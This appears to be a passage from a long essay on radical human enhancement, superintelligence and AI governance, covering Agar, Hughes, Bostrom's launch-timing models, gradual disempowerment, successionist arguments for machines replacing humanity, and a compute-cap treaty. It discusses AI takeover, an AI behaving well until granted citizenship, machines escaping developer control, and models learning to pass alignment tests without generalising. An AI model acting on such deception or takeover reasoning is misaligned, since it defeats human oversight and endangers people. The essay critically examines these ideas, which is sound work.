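A person who would never choose radical enhancement might still have to live alongside people who did. Agar compares the difference in ability between posthumans and humans to that between humans and chimpanzees. Humans don't negotiate with chimpanzees or ask them to vote, and he thinks posthumans might treat humans merely as a means in the same way. Beings who expected to live for many centuries, for example, would have more to lose from disease and might test their medicines on people with only a few decades left.

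Posthumans might treat people kindly and still be so far ahead that people could neither understand their reasons nor resist their decisions. People would then no longer govern themselves, however well they lived. Similarly, chimpanzees in a good sanctuary have food and medical care, but their keepers decide where they live and whether they breed.

The bioethicists George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi (2002) wanted the law to treat inheritable genetic modification as a crime against humanity, because they feared that posthumans might enslave ordinary people or that ordinary people might attack first. Bostrom expects a continuum of abilities instead of two hostile camps. He notes that the tallest 90 per cent of the population could already enslave the shortest tenth, but laws and institutions prevent it.

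That comparison works for moderate differences. Tall people need short people as colleagues, customers and voters, and neither group can outwit the other. A group that needed nothing from ordinary people and could easily deceive them would have much less reason to obey their laws. Bostrom treats this case differently, arguing that anyone planning to create a being capable of taking over the planet would be obliged to make sure it was humane, and that a programmer should have to make a strong case that launching a superintelligence was safer than the alternative. He and Agar largely agree on this point.

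Some transhumanists say that opposing the creation of posthumans is prejudice. Agar replies that racism and sexism harm existing people, whereas deciding not to create posthumans leaves no posthuman worse off.

Agar allows one exception. If having posthuman children is the only way to avoid the apocalypse, he writes, "then I say go for it." Someone who thinks that only radically enhanced people could align a superintelligence can therefore accept everything he says about the value of human life and still favour enhancement. But if governments could prevent the catastrophe by stopping the construction of superintelligence, enhancement would not be the only way to avoid it, and the exception would not apply.

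### Does it help if the change is gradual?

James Hughes, one of four transhumanists whom Agar criticised in *Humanity's End*, argued with him for fifteen years and now agrees with half of Agar's argument. In *Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans*, Hughes (2026) holds that Agar described a real danger but was wrong about its source. He thinks Agar's argument is weak against gradual, democratic enhancement but strong against superintelligent machines.

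Hughes denies that a sharp boundary separates enhanced people from other humans. Humans have already adopted fire, eyeglasses, vaccines, cochlear implants and antidepressants, and none of these produced a species with separate interests. He imagines a woman who receives a brain implant for dementia and then a gene therapy that slows ageing. She is still somebody's daughter, and she still votes, pays taxes and grieves. People would become enhanced one at a time, through medical systems that democracies can regulate and fund.

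The literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles goes further, saying that people are already posthuman because they depend so heavily on computers to process information and make decisions. Gardels (2026), in *We Are Already Post-Human*, pairs this with the technology writer Kevin Kelly's view that people are merging with machines step by step, without crossing a dramatic threshold.

Agar had answered the argument from gradualness twelve years earlier, when the philosopher John Danaher put it to him. Agar pointed out that dementia is usually gradual, and people still try to prevent it. Sudden change is more frightening, but gradual change can have the same result.

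The dementia example shows that a gradual change can be bad, but growing up is gradual too, so gradualness alone doesn't determine whether enhancement would be good. Dementia and growing up differ in whether people would welcome the result, and gradual enhancement would make that easier to judge. Children can see what adults are like before they become adults, but nobody today can meet a posthuman. If each generation were only slightly more able than the last, people could see how the change affected their neighbours and stop if they disliked it.

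However, they might not notice what they were losing. Suppose each step removes 2 per cent of what remains of the original people's values, but brings enough new benefits that everyone at the time approves. After 50 steps, only about 36 per cent of the original values remain. Nobody approved the total loss, because people's values were changing with each step. Kelly thinks people now living through the merger with machines will see its full extent only in retrospect, which supports this worry.

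Gradual enhancement does more to answer Agar's fear of domination. If abilities rise slowly and nearly everyone has access to enhancement, no group gets far ahead of its contemporaries. But some families would refuse it, and after enough generations their descendants would be far behind, even at a slow pace. Hughes would rely on democratic institutions to protect them. Bronstein notes that Agar doubts posthumans would come to recognise everyone's common personhood, given that humans still deny chimpanzees political protection.

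On most current forecasts, gradual enhancement would also be too slow to help with AI. People who wanted to keep pace with a technology that improves every year would have to change too fast for anyone to reconsider. The programme that Yudkowsky and Soares want is more defensible, mainly because its researchers could remain near the upper end of the human range. A gain of 50 points in one generation would still be very abrupt.

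### An immigration policy for machines

Hughes would admit machines to the moral and political community if they turn out to be conscious. He has argued for more than thirty years that personhood should not depend on being human. But he expects very few machine minds to fit into human society, because engineers could build a much wider range of minds than evolution has produced in mammals. He suggests that even a cognitively enhanced elephant would be more likely to fit in as a citizen.

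He therefore proposes what he calls a conservative immigration policy for machines. Democratic states would decide whether anyone may create AI with a will of its own. If such minds appeared, governments would cautiously evaluate their values and behaviour, and extend their legal status as they earned trust. Full personhood would be possible eventually, but a company could not obtain it for a product just by claiming the product was conscious.

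Hughes supports open borders for people and admits the irony. He explains that human migrants belong to a familiar species with familiar needs, whereas the people who build AI admit that they don't know what they are building. Agar's point about prejudice explains the difference better. A government harms someone who already exists when it turns away a refugee, but not when it forbids the creation of a machine mind.

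Machines may not differ from enhanced people in the way Hughes describes. He says superintelligent machines are "arriving all at once", but companies have released AI models in a long series of improvements, and people have become used to each one. If gradual change were enough to make posthumans acceptable, it might make these machines acceptable too. Hughes's better reason for treating them differently is that enhanced humans would keep their families, their vulnerable bodies and a stake in existing institutions. That reason favours modest enhancement over AI, but it would not apply to an emulation that had left its body and could copy itself.

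His policy also depends on governments being able to judge a machine's values, which developers can't yet do reliably. A system seeking citizenship would have an incentive to behave well until it became a citizen. An immigration officer can detain a traveller while checking their papers, but a machine capable of escaping its developers' control would not need legal status to become dangerous, so governments would have to act before anyone built it.

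Hughes adds that billionaires are already the hostile posthumans Agar feared. Money gives them political influence, control of information and the means of mass surveillance, and he thinks they already see their interests as separate from everyone else's. The comparison shows that people can lose control of their society to others with ordinary brains. But billionaires grow old, depend on employees and can lose lawsuits, so they are much easier to restrain than a superintelligence would be.

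### Does the word "superhuman" shrink the idea of a human?

People might also give up something valuable without changing their bodies. The philosopher Vallor (2024) argues in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* that calling machines "superhuman" devalues human agency. Vallor says that AI systems have no consciousness, feel no joy or fear, and have no sense of their place in the world. Calling them more than human because they solve problems faster implies that consciousness, empathy and moral judgement are not an important part of being human. People who believe this may hand over decisions they ought to make themselves.

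At a conference in 2023, Vallor put the point to Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who often warns about superhuman AI. Bengio asked in reply why a silicon machine could not perform the same computations as the brain, if the brain is a machine. A Nautilus article on Vallor's book *The AI Mirror* observes that it is easy to see people and machines as relatives once someone has decided that people are mindless machines.

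Bengio's question about what machines could eventually do is a good one. AI has become far more capable since Vallor wrote, and nobody has a reliable test for consciousness, so she may be too confident that AI is "dark inside". But her complaint is mainly about which abilities people choose to count, and a machine could beat every human at every measurable task without caring about anyone.

An AI could be extremely dangerous without being conscious. Vallor accepts that unreliable AI is a danger in weapons and critical infrastructure and that governments need to control it better, but she thinks they can say so without calling it superhuman. People can still warn about superintelligence despite this criticism, because they need only claim that a machine might become better than humans at achieving its goals.

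Her criticism is a stronger objection to the wish to keep pace with machines. When Musk says that, to a fast computer, talking to people would be like talking to trees, he treats slowness as a human defect. By that measure, a father who sits with a frightened child for an hour has conveyed very little information. Someone who thinks the hour was well spent has less reason to want a brain implant, but would still need protection from a machine that could decide the child's future in the father's place.

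## Can superintelligent machines secure the future, and for whom?

A machine able to make decisions in people's place might also be able to cure a child's cancer or prevent a nuclear war. Some people who take the danger from AI seriously still hope that superintelligence will secure the future, but they disagree about whose future it would be. Some think an aligned superintelligence would guard humanity against disease, war and every other threat, so human extinction would mean it had failed completely. Others think machines could take humanity's place, and that this would be a success even if no humans were left.

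### A guardian against other dangers

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom made the case for a guardian by arguing that the order in which dangerous technologies arrive matters. If people learn to engineer plagues or build molecular-scale weapons first, they have to survive those and then the arrival of superintelligence. If an aligned superintelligence comes first, it can help them with whatever follows. For example, it might design a treatment for a new virus or find an agreement that two hostile governments would both keep.

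He also distinguished between state risks and step risks. A state risk, such as an asteroid impact, lasts for as long as humanity remains vulnerable, while a step risk comes only once, when people make a particular change. Suppose the dangers other than AI together have a 0.1 per cent chance of causing extinction each year. Humanity's chance of surviving for 1,000 years is then about 37 per cent. If superintelligence brings a one-time 20 per cent risk of extinction and then removes all the other risks, the chance is 80 per cent.

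But the result depends on the yearly risk, which nobody knows. At 0.01 per cent a year, humanity would have a 90 per cent chance of surviving the 1,000 years without superintelligence. People could also build superintelligence later. Even at 0.1 per cent a year, waiting 50 years would add only about 5 percentage points of risk. That would be worth accepting if alignment research in that time reduced the risk of building superintelligence from 20 per cent to 10.

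### How long is it worth waiting?

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only the interests of people already alive. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure nearly everything that kills them, including ageing. He therefore compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have a dangerous operation, and rejects the common comparison of building superintelligence to playing Russian roulette.

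His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 more years to live. He assumes that with it, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, giving people about 1,400 more years on average. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33 per cent.

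A second model allows people to wait while safety research reduces the risk. The wait that gives existing people the most years of life is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

where *p* is the risk if the launch happens today, *r* is the rate at which research reduces that risk, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly chances of dying before and after a successful launch. If the formula gives a negative number, the best choice is to launch immediately. Waiting another year makes sense only if that year's research would save more people from a failed launch than would die in the meantime of other causes.

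Suppose the risk today is 20 per cent and research reduces it by a tenth each year, so that *r* is 0.105. With *m*₀ at 1/40 and *m*₁ at 1/1,400, the best wait is 0.67 years, or about 8 months. The risk at launch would still be 18.6 per cent. The following table gives some other waiting times from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, along with the risk at which launching is optimal under the formula.

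| Yearly reduction in risk | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% | Launch once risk is down to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | 14.3 years | 69% |
| 10% | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 19% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3% |

The last column shows how much danger is acceptable under the model. If safety research is slow, the model's best option is to launch a machine that will probably kill everyone, because a small chance of living for 1,400 years outweighs the near certainty of living for 40. Few people would take that gamble, and Bostrom tries versions in which later years count for less. Discounting the future by 3 per cent a year lengthens the wait in the example from 8 months to 2.6 years. But if life after the launch would also be twice as good, the best choice is to launch immediately.

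The short waits also depend on the model's simplifying assumption that everyone has the same 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day amounts to 62 million a year, which is only about 0.75 per cent of the world's population, because most people are far from old age. With 0.75 per cent in the formula, the best wait in the example rises from 8 months to more than 11 years, and the risk at launch falls to 6 per cent. The best wait is probably closer to ten years, since the death rate among people alive today will rise as they get older.

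In a more detailed model, Bostrom separates the years before anyone can build AGI from a pause afterwards. He expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the finished system, so he favours moving quickly to AGI and then pausing for months or a few years before deploying it fully, a strategy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also accepts that an effective anti-ageing treatment developed without AGI could justify waiting much longer, perhaps 50 years. Transhumanist medicine could therefore contribute to AI safety without making anyone smarter, because people who expect to live longer have less reason to hurry.

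The best launch date under the model varies from person to person. Bostrom thinks people who are old, ill or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. But people also care about their grandchildren, and many care about generations who do not exist yet. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom argued that for someone who counts all possible future people equally, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. He has not retracted that argument. His new paper leaves future generations aside, and he says it does not support any particular policy by itself.

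Critics doubt that readers will remember these limits. One commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that its conclusion depends on a strange assumption that should have been stated more prominently. Someone replied that "existing people" is in the paper's subtitle, and that voters and governments usually care about an even narrower group, since they give little weight to foreigners. The Swedish statistician Olle Häggström calls the paper an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. At 58, he has less time to wait than most people, but he thinks the race to superintelligence may kill him before he reaches 65.

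### Can developers make a guardian trustworthy?

A guardian would need to stay aligned in situations its developers had been unable to test. Recent evidence on whether alignment training carries over to new situations is mixed. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic reported an encouraging result. After they trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, misbehaviour fell to about zero on a test that put the models themselves into fictional dilemmas. Stories about AI systems behaving well and documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped.

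The team also tried training models directly on cases like those in the test. The models then scored better on the test but no better on separate audits. It seems a model can learn reasons that apply in many situations, but training it on one kind of problem may teach it only how to pass the test.

Jack Lindsey (2026), who works on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) at Anthropic, was less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, he wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two findings are compatible, since some methods can work well while most do not. Both come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in appearing able to control its models, so Lindsey's admission is more credible than a similar success story would be.

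Even perfect test results would not be enough to show that a machine guardian is safe. If a system behaves well in 1,000 independent tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent. A guardian with that failure rate might fail 3,000 times in a million important decisions. This calculation assumes that the real decisions resemble the tests, but nobody can test a machine by giving it real power over the whole world and then taking that power back if it fails.

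Alignment also leaves open whose wishes the machine would follow. A system that did exactly what its makers wanted could protect them and subdue everyone else. People would have to trust a company or a government as well as the machine. A dictator protected by an obedient machine would be much harder to overthrow than one protected by an army, because soldiers can refuse orders.

### Losing influence without a revolt

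People could lose control even if no AI system ever rebelled or deceived anyone. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they need human participation. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas spread only if people repeat them. As AI takes over these roles, institutions will have less reason to serve human interests.

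In rich countries, about half of tax revenue comes from income tax and social security contributions, most of it paid out of wages. A government that depends on taxing wages has a strong interest in healthy, educated and cooperative citizens. If most revenue came from companies run by AI, that interest would be weaker, as it already is in some countries that depend on oil revenue. Citizens could still vote but would lose the ability to strike, and AI systems could do much of the policing.

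Kulveit and colleagues add that losses in one area would lead to losses in others. Companies that no longer needed workers would have more money to influence governments, which could change the law in the companies' favour. Each step might look sensible, because a manager who kept human staff when machines were cheaper would lose customers, and a minister who refused AI advice would make worse decisions than a rival who took it.

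*Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) describes an interview with Tao Lin, who works on safeguards at Anthropic. Lin expects almost everyone to become permanently unemployable and dependent on government welfare. He said that "people should be angry at me and everyone else developing AI", but added that he lives in a bubble and won't meet them.

A defender of the guardian could answer that if everyone had an aligned AI adviser, the advisers would warn people that they were losing power and help them organise. That would be valuable, and people in democracies could also vote themselves a share of the companies' profits before they lost their influence. But a warning does not remove the pressure to compete. Workers in a declining industry often know what is happening to them and still face that pressure.

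A guardian with complete power would bring about the same loss deliberately. In *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026), an employee of a large AI company says that permanent rule by a benevolent machine is not his preferred outcome, but he sees no alternative once superintelligence exists, and he is more afraid that everyone will die. After three weeks in San Francisco, Teslo found that many people there regard such a handover as one of the better outcomes. It may be better than extinction, but it is still the situation Agar feared, in which people live well and no longer govern themselves.

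According to Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, the writer Scott Alexander argues that people should simply ask a superintelligence of godlike ability and benevolence to arrange the universe as it sees fit. Alexander has also written that banning superintelligence forever would condemn humanity to "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave". But people who left every important decision to a wiser being would be more childlike than people who made their own mistakes. His argument about the early grave is stronger, since a superintelligence might prevent deaths that people could not.

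In an October 2026 interview, Musk said that humans could not keep final control of machines a million times more intelligent than they are, and that he expected the machines to treat people as people treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve. According to 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese translation of the interview, he would make AI safe by giving it a strong desire for truth and a curiosity about the universe, so that it found human civilisation too interesting to destroy. But curiosity is poor protection. Scientists are curious about mice, and they kill millions of them every year to learn more. A curious machine might also decide that it could learn enough from a few thousand people, or from humanity's records.

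### Machines as humanity's heirs

Successionists would mind less if the reserve were empty. The roboticist Hans Moravec gave the classic statement of their view in *Mind Children* (1988). He described intelligent machines as humanity's children, who would learn from their parents, surpass them and eventually go their own way while the parents faded out. He thought little would be lost, because the machines could remember almost everything about people and perhaps preserve the workings of individual minds.

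Other successionists give different reasons. The computer scientist Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for work on how machines learn from rewards, argues mainly that succession is inevitable and that people should prepare for it instead of resisting. The philosopher Derek Shiller argued in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) that people have a strong moral reason to give future generations a much better world if they can do so with comparatively little sacrifice. He concluded that if people could create artificial beings with far better lives than humans have, humanity should arrange its own extinction so that those beings could use the planet's resources.

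Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI market-research firm, holds symposia about what he calls a "worthy successor", an AI so capable and valuable that people would be glad for it to decide the future instead of them. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes one in New York in September 2025. Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it. If AI could carry the flame much further, he asked, shouldn't people let it? The audience included staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. A researcher from one large AI company said afterwards that he didn't mind if no humans survived, since AI had learned from human writing and the human spirit would in some sense live on.

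The view has supporters outside these meetings. Vox traces its recent growth partly to effective accelerationism, a movement founded in 2022 by the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who says it has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". Torres (2025) recounts in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* that the computer scientist Jaron Lanier has said he meets many AI workers who think it would be good to wipe people out. These anecdotes don't show how common successionism is among AI researchers, and a symposium on replacing humanity naturally attracts people who like the idea.

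Musk has moved towards successionist language, although his position is unclear. In August 2014 he wrote on Twitter that he hoped humans were not just "the biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence, a post that Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* starts from. A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main software. On 5 October 2026 Musk wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) reported that he had reframed his old warning while still pointing out the risks of AI.

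Many readers took the post as an endorsement of replacing humanity, but in an interview broadcast on 1 December Musk said he was still on humanity's side. According to 虎嗅网, he said that people might be only a bootloader, but that ideally a superintelligence would watch over them. He also said he had fallen out with Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, because Page called him a "speciesist" for worrying about humanity's survival.

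Musk judges success differently in his two statements. Suppose that in 2200 machines have spread to a thousand stars and the last human has died. Humanity would have served its purpose as a bootloader, and if the machines were conscious and happy, Shiller could call the result a great improvement. Under Bostrom's timing model, the launch would be a total failure if it had killed everyone alive at the time. No technical discovery could settle this disagreement, because the two sides want to secure different things.

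### Is succession inevitable?

Sutton set out his argument for inevitability in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel:

1. No government or other organisation speaks for humanity as a whole, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

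He concluded that power would pass either to AI or to augmented humans. A transhumanist could therefore accept all four steps and treat them as a reason to augment humans.

His argument doesn't establish when this will happen. If the chance of succession were only 1 per cent per century, succession would eventually be almost certain, but the chance of it happening within 7,000 years would be only about even. People could do a great deal in that time to shape their successors. The first step of his argument is also weaker than it looks, because countries without a common government have agreed to restrict biological weapons and ozone-depleting chemicals.

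Predicting that something is inevitable can also help to make it happen. Musk has said that no individual can stop the global race, so he can only watch or take part, and that taking part at least gives him some influence. If the leaders of ten companies all reason this way, all ten will race, even if they would all have preferred to stop together. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) criticises technology leaders for presenting superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep humanity safe from it.

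*The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025) suggests why successionism may appeal to people who build AI. Someone who believes that their work might end humanity, but wants to keep doing it, is under pressure to find a story in which they are still a hero, and successionism provides one. This might explain why some people believe it, but it doesn't show that they are wrong, and critics of AI also have motives for their beliefs. Still, this pressure is a good reason to examine the remaining premises carefully.

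Even if succession were certain, that would not make it good. Everyone now alive will die, but most people still think it matters when and how.

### Would the successors feel anything?

Faggella's flame is consciousness, so his argument fails if machines have none. A galaxy of brilliant machines that felt nothing would contain no happiness. In an episode of Faggella's podcast called "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside", the astronomer Martin Rees, a former president of the Royal Society, describes humanity as a stepping stone to new forms of intelligence (The Trajectory's *Martin Rees*). Nobody has a reliable test for whether a machine meets the condition in that title. Asking the machine wouldn't settle the question, since AI systems learn from human writing about feelings and could describe an inner life without having one.

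Someone who cares only about the total amount of happiness should delay replacing humanity with machines if research could settle whether the machines would be conscious and the risk of extinction in the meantime is low. A successionist might argue that even a small chance of consciousness is enough to justify replacement. If machines could support 1,000 times as much happiness as humans, and there were a 10 per cent chance that they were conscious, their expected happiness would still be 100 times greater. That calculation leaves out the option of waiting, because it compares replacing humanity now with never creating machine successors. Suppose there is an even chance that a particular kind of machine would be conscious, and that 50 years of research could settle the question. At a 0.1 per cent yearly risk of extinction from other causes, waiting would carry about a 5 per cent risk of extinction,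 compared with a 50 per cent chance that replacing humanity immediately would end all happiness permanently.

This argument assumes that research can eventually answer the question. If it can't, Rees's condition will never clearly be met. Even consciousness would not be enough, because a conscious machine could be miserable. A company that designed machines to work without rest might create enormous suffering, and a successor civilisation could copy that suffering across the galaxy.

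### Does it matter whose happiness it is?

Page's charge of speciesism depends on the premise that happiness has the same value whoever experiences it. If a machine and a human would suffer equally, it seems wrong to ignore the machine's suffering just because it has no body. The Vox reporter Sigal Samuel objects that value is always value to somebody, not value from some cosmic vantage point, and that humans are valuable to themselves.

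The philosopher Bernard Williams made a similar argument in *The Human Prejudice* (2006). Parents can put their own child first without believing that the child is objectively more valuable, and Williams thought people could be loyal to humanity in much the same way. Successionists can answer that loyalty has limits. Parents may feed their own child first, but they may not buy that child toys if it means letting a hundred other children starve. Successionists would say that loyalty to humanity likewise could not justify keeping humanity alive if that prevented trillions of happy beings from existing.

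But those trillions of beings do not exist yet, and unlike a starving child whom nobody helps, they will not suffer if nobody builds them. Philosophers have disagreed for decades about whether there is a strong reason to create happy beings, and people who think there is will not be satisfied by this argument.

Replacing humanity is hard to justify even if the goal is to create as much happiness as possible. Earth receives only about one two-billionth of the Sun's energy, so machines could leave the planet to people and still use nearly all of the rest. Shiller's argument applies to a choice between humans and better beings competing for one planet's resources. Machines that could spread to the stars would not face that choice, and they would lose almost nothing by leaving humanity alone.

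Émile Torres, the philosopher who helped to coin the TESCREAL label, doubts that superintelligent machines would secure the future for humans. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, distinguishes a "replacement view", on which posthumans should take humanity's place, from a "coexistence view", on which both could survive. Torres thinks coexistence would quickly turn into replacement, because posthumans would have no reason to keep people who were useless to them and still used up resources.

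Healthy people already look after others who can't work, including relatives with severe dementia, without expecting anything in return, and this argument implies that they wouldn't. If posthumans cared about people even slightly, the few resources needed to preserve Earth would not stop them. If they cared only about using every available resource, Torres would be right, and they would not spare even that small amount. Coexistence therefore depends on what the posthumans would value, which for machines is the alignment problem. A successionist who opposes aligning AI with human values has very little basis for promising that humans would survive.

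### Who has agreed to it?

Bostrom's patient chooses whether to have the operation, but billions of people would have no say in the launch of a superintelligence. In *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, Torres (2026) says that almost none of the world's 8.3 billion people want machines to take over. Torres strongly doubts that the rest would change their minds if they understood what was on offer, and criticises supporters for giving little thought to how the transition would happen. Torres predicts that war might follow if people refused to hand over power, but advocates only debate and persuasion.

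The available evidence supports Torres's general point. According to Teslo, the polling firm Blue Rose Research asked just over 2,000 Americans about Silicon Valley's visions of an AI utopia, and respondents did not find them desirable. In these visions people survive and live in comfort, so replacing humanity would presumably be even less popular.

Successionists can reply that no generation agrees to its replacement. Ancient Romans did not consent to the modern world, and many of them would have hated it. But the Romans lived out their lives before their descendants replaced them, and they had raised those descendants or could have. Handing the world to machines while its present inhabitants are still alive is closer to evicting them than to ordinary generational change.

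Shiller's proposal could avoid this objection, because humanity could in principle die out without anyone being killed if people stopped having children. In practice, it would need nearly everyone to cooperate for a very long time. If 99.9 per cent of people had no children, the remaining 8.3 million could continue the species. Growing by 1 per cent a year, they would number 8.3 billion again in about 700 years. To complete the replacement, someone would have to forcibly stop them from having children.

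Torres goes further and accuses mainstream transhumanists of favouring human extinction too. Torres argues that people such as Altman, who wants to merge with machines, would also let posthumans replace the human species, and differ from successionists mainly in wanting to become the posthumans themselves. Torres knows the movement from the inside, having belonged to it from 2009 to 2019, according to *The Media Is Failing Us* (Torres, 2026). Torres also doubts that anyone would survive uploading, so even enthusiasts who expected it to make them posthuman might simply die.

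Calling all of this "extinction" blurs the difference between people who choose to become posthuman and people who decline. If everyone chose freely to become posthuman and survived the change, the human species would disappear without anyone dying or being overruled. Hughes would say that nobody had been replaced. Torres's objection is much stronger on behalf of people who decline. A biologist at the New York symposium wanted AI to work out how to merge with humans and then control its own evolution, and he accepted that only a select group of people would make it through.

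## Could collective governance do the job instead?

People who don't want to merge with machines or give way to them can try to stop anyone from building superintelligence before it is safe. Supporters of this approach think safety depends more on what people agree to build than on how clever individuals are. Its main advantage over augmentation is that nobody has to solve alignment to enforce a limit, since an inspector in a data centre only needs to know what the chips are doing. But governments that distrust each other would have to keep an agreement for years, perhaps decades.

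### A call for prohibition

The best-known demand for a limit is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the non-profit Future of Life Institute released on 22 October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that developers can do it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. It doesn't specify who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus, or how anyone would enforce the ban.

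This vagueness probably helped attract a very mixed group of supporters. According to *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), they include Hinton and Bengio, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the Pope's adviser on AI. The institute's pages give different signature totals, 71,390 and 134,015.

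The Future of Life Institute also polled 2,000 American adults. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64 per cent thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5 per cent supported fast, unregulated development. The institute is a campaign group and gave people short descriptions of the technology first, so the exact figures deserve some caution. But Gallup found a similar preference in a separate survey, in which 80 per cent of American adults wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9 per cent preferred speed. Neither poll shows how many people would still support a limit after losing money or access to a better medicine because of it.

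### A draft treaty

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) drafts a treaty that borrows from the agreements on nuclear and chemical weapons. The most detailed proposal since then comes from MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky founded. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the computing power and research that go into new AI systems.

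The limits on computing apply to the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers could train models freely with fewer than 10²² operations, would need approval and monitoring between 10²² and 10²⁴, and would be banned from training above 10²⁴. The upper limit is strict, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations in 2025. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still build specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

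Governments would check compliance by tracking the chips, which are expensive and come from very few factories. They would register every new chip and find the old ones using sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and inspections. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored building. If each chip does about 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, 16 of them would take a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one. Someone could therefore pass the lower threshold without being monitored, but would struggle to train anything the treaty bans.

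The research limits would cover work that makes general AI more capable or makes cheating easier to hide. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this work, so intelligence agencies could track them, partly by interviewing them. If a country broke the rules or refused to join, the coalition would start with diplomacy and sanctions, then could take stronger measures to disrupt the project. The restrictions would end when alignment researchers had built a record of success over several years and experts agreed that their methods would work on superintelligence.

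### Would rivals cheat?

In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa gives a slowdown "zero chance", both because of China and because he thinks Elon Musk would never slow down. A country or company that stopped alone would achieve little. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

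Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the laboratories to players in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating whatever the other does, but both do better if neither cheats. Whether this comparison is right depends on how dangerous the players think superintelligence is. Suppose two countries each value a world in which both stop at 100 points. A country that cheats and builds superintelligence alone gets 150 points if all goes well, but nothing if there is a catastrophe. If its leaders put the risk at 10 per cent, cheating is worth 135 points on average, so they will cheat. If they put it at 40 per cent, cheating is worth only 90, so they would rather stop, provided the other country does too.

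Leaders then need to know whether their rival has stopped. For example, if the risk is 40 per cent, and falling behind a rival is worth 30 points on average while racing against it is worth 48, stopping is the better choice only for a country that is at least 64 per cent sure its rival has stopped. Leaders therefore have to believe in the danger and be able to check on each other. Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, illustrated the need to believe in the danger in 2025 with two drivers racing towards a wall, where "the person who wins is the person who swerves at the end".

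Earlier treaties show how much inspection matters. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspectors, and secretly ran a huge germ-warfare programme for years afterwards. The Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors, and by 2023 its members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles, but Syria used chemical weapons after joining. Inspectors can make cheating harder but not impossible, which may not be enough if a single successful violation could kill everyone.

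### Better algorithms weaken the limits

A limit on computing becomes less effective as researchers find ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number needed falls by a factor of three every year. If the yearly factor is *a*, then after log 100 / log *a* years a legal training run will produce a model as capable as one that now takes 100 times as many operations. After log 16 / log *a* years, a single chip will provide the same capability as the 16 chips that anyone may keep provide now.

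| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Years until a legal run matches one now 100 times larger | Years until one chip does the work of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4 | 2.5 |
| 1.5 times | 11 | 7 |
| 1.2 times | 25 | 15 |
| 1.1 times | 48 | 29 |

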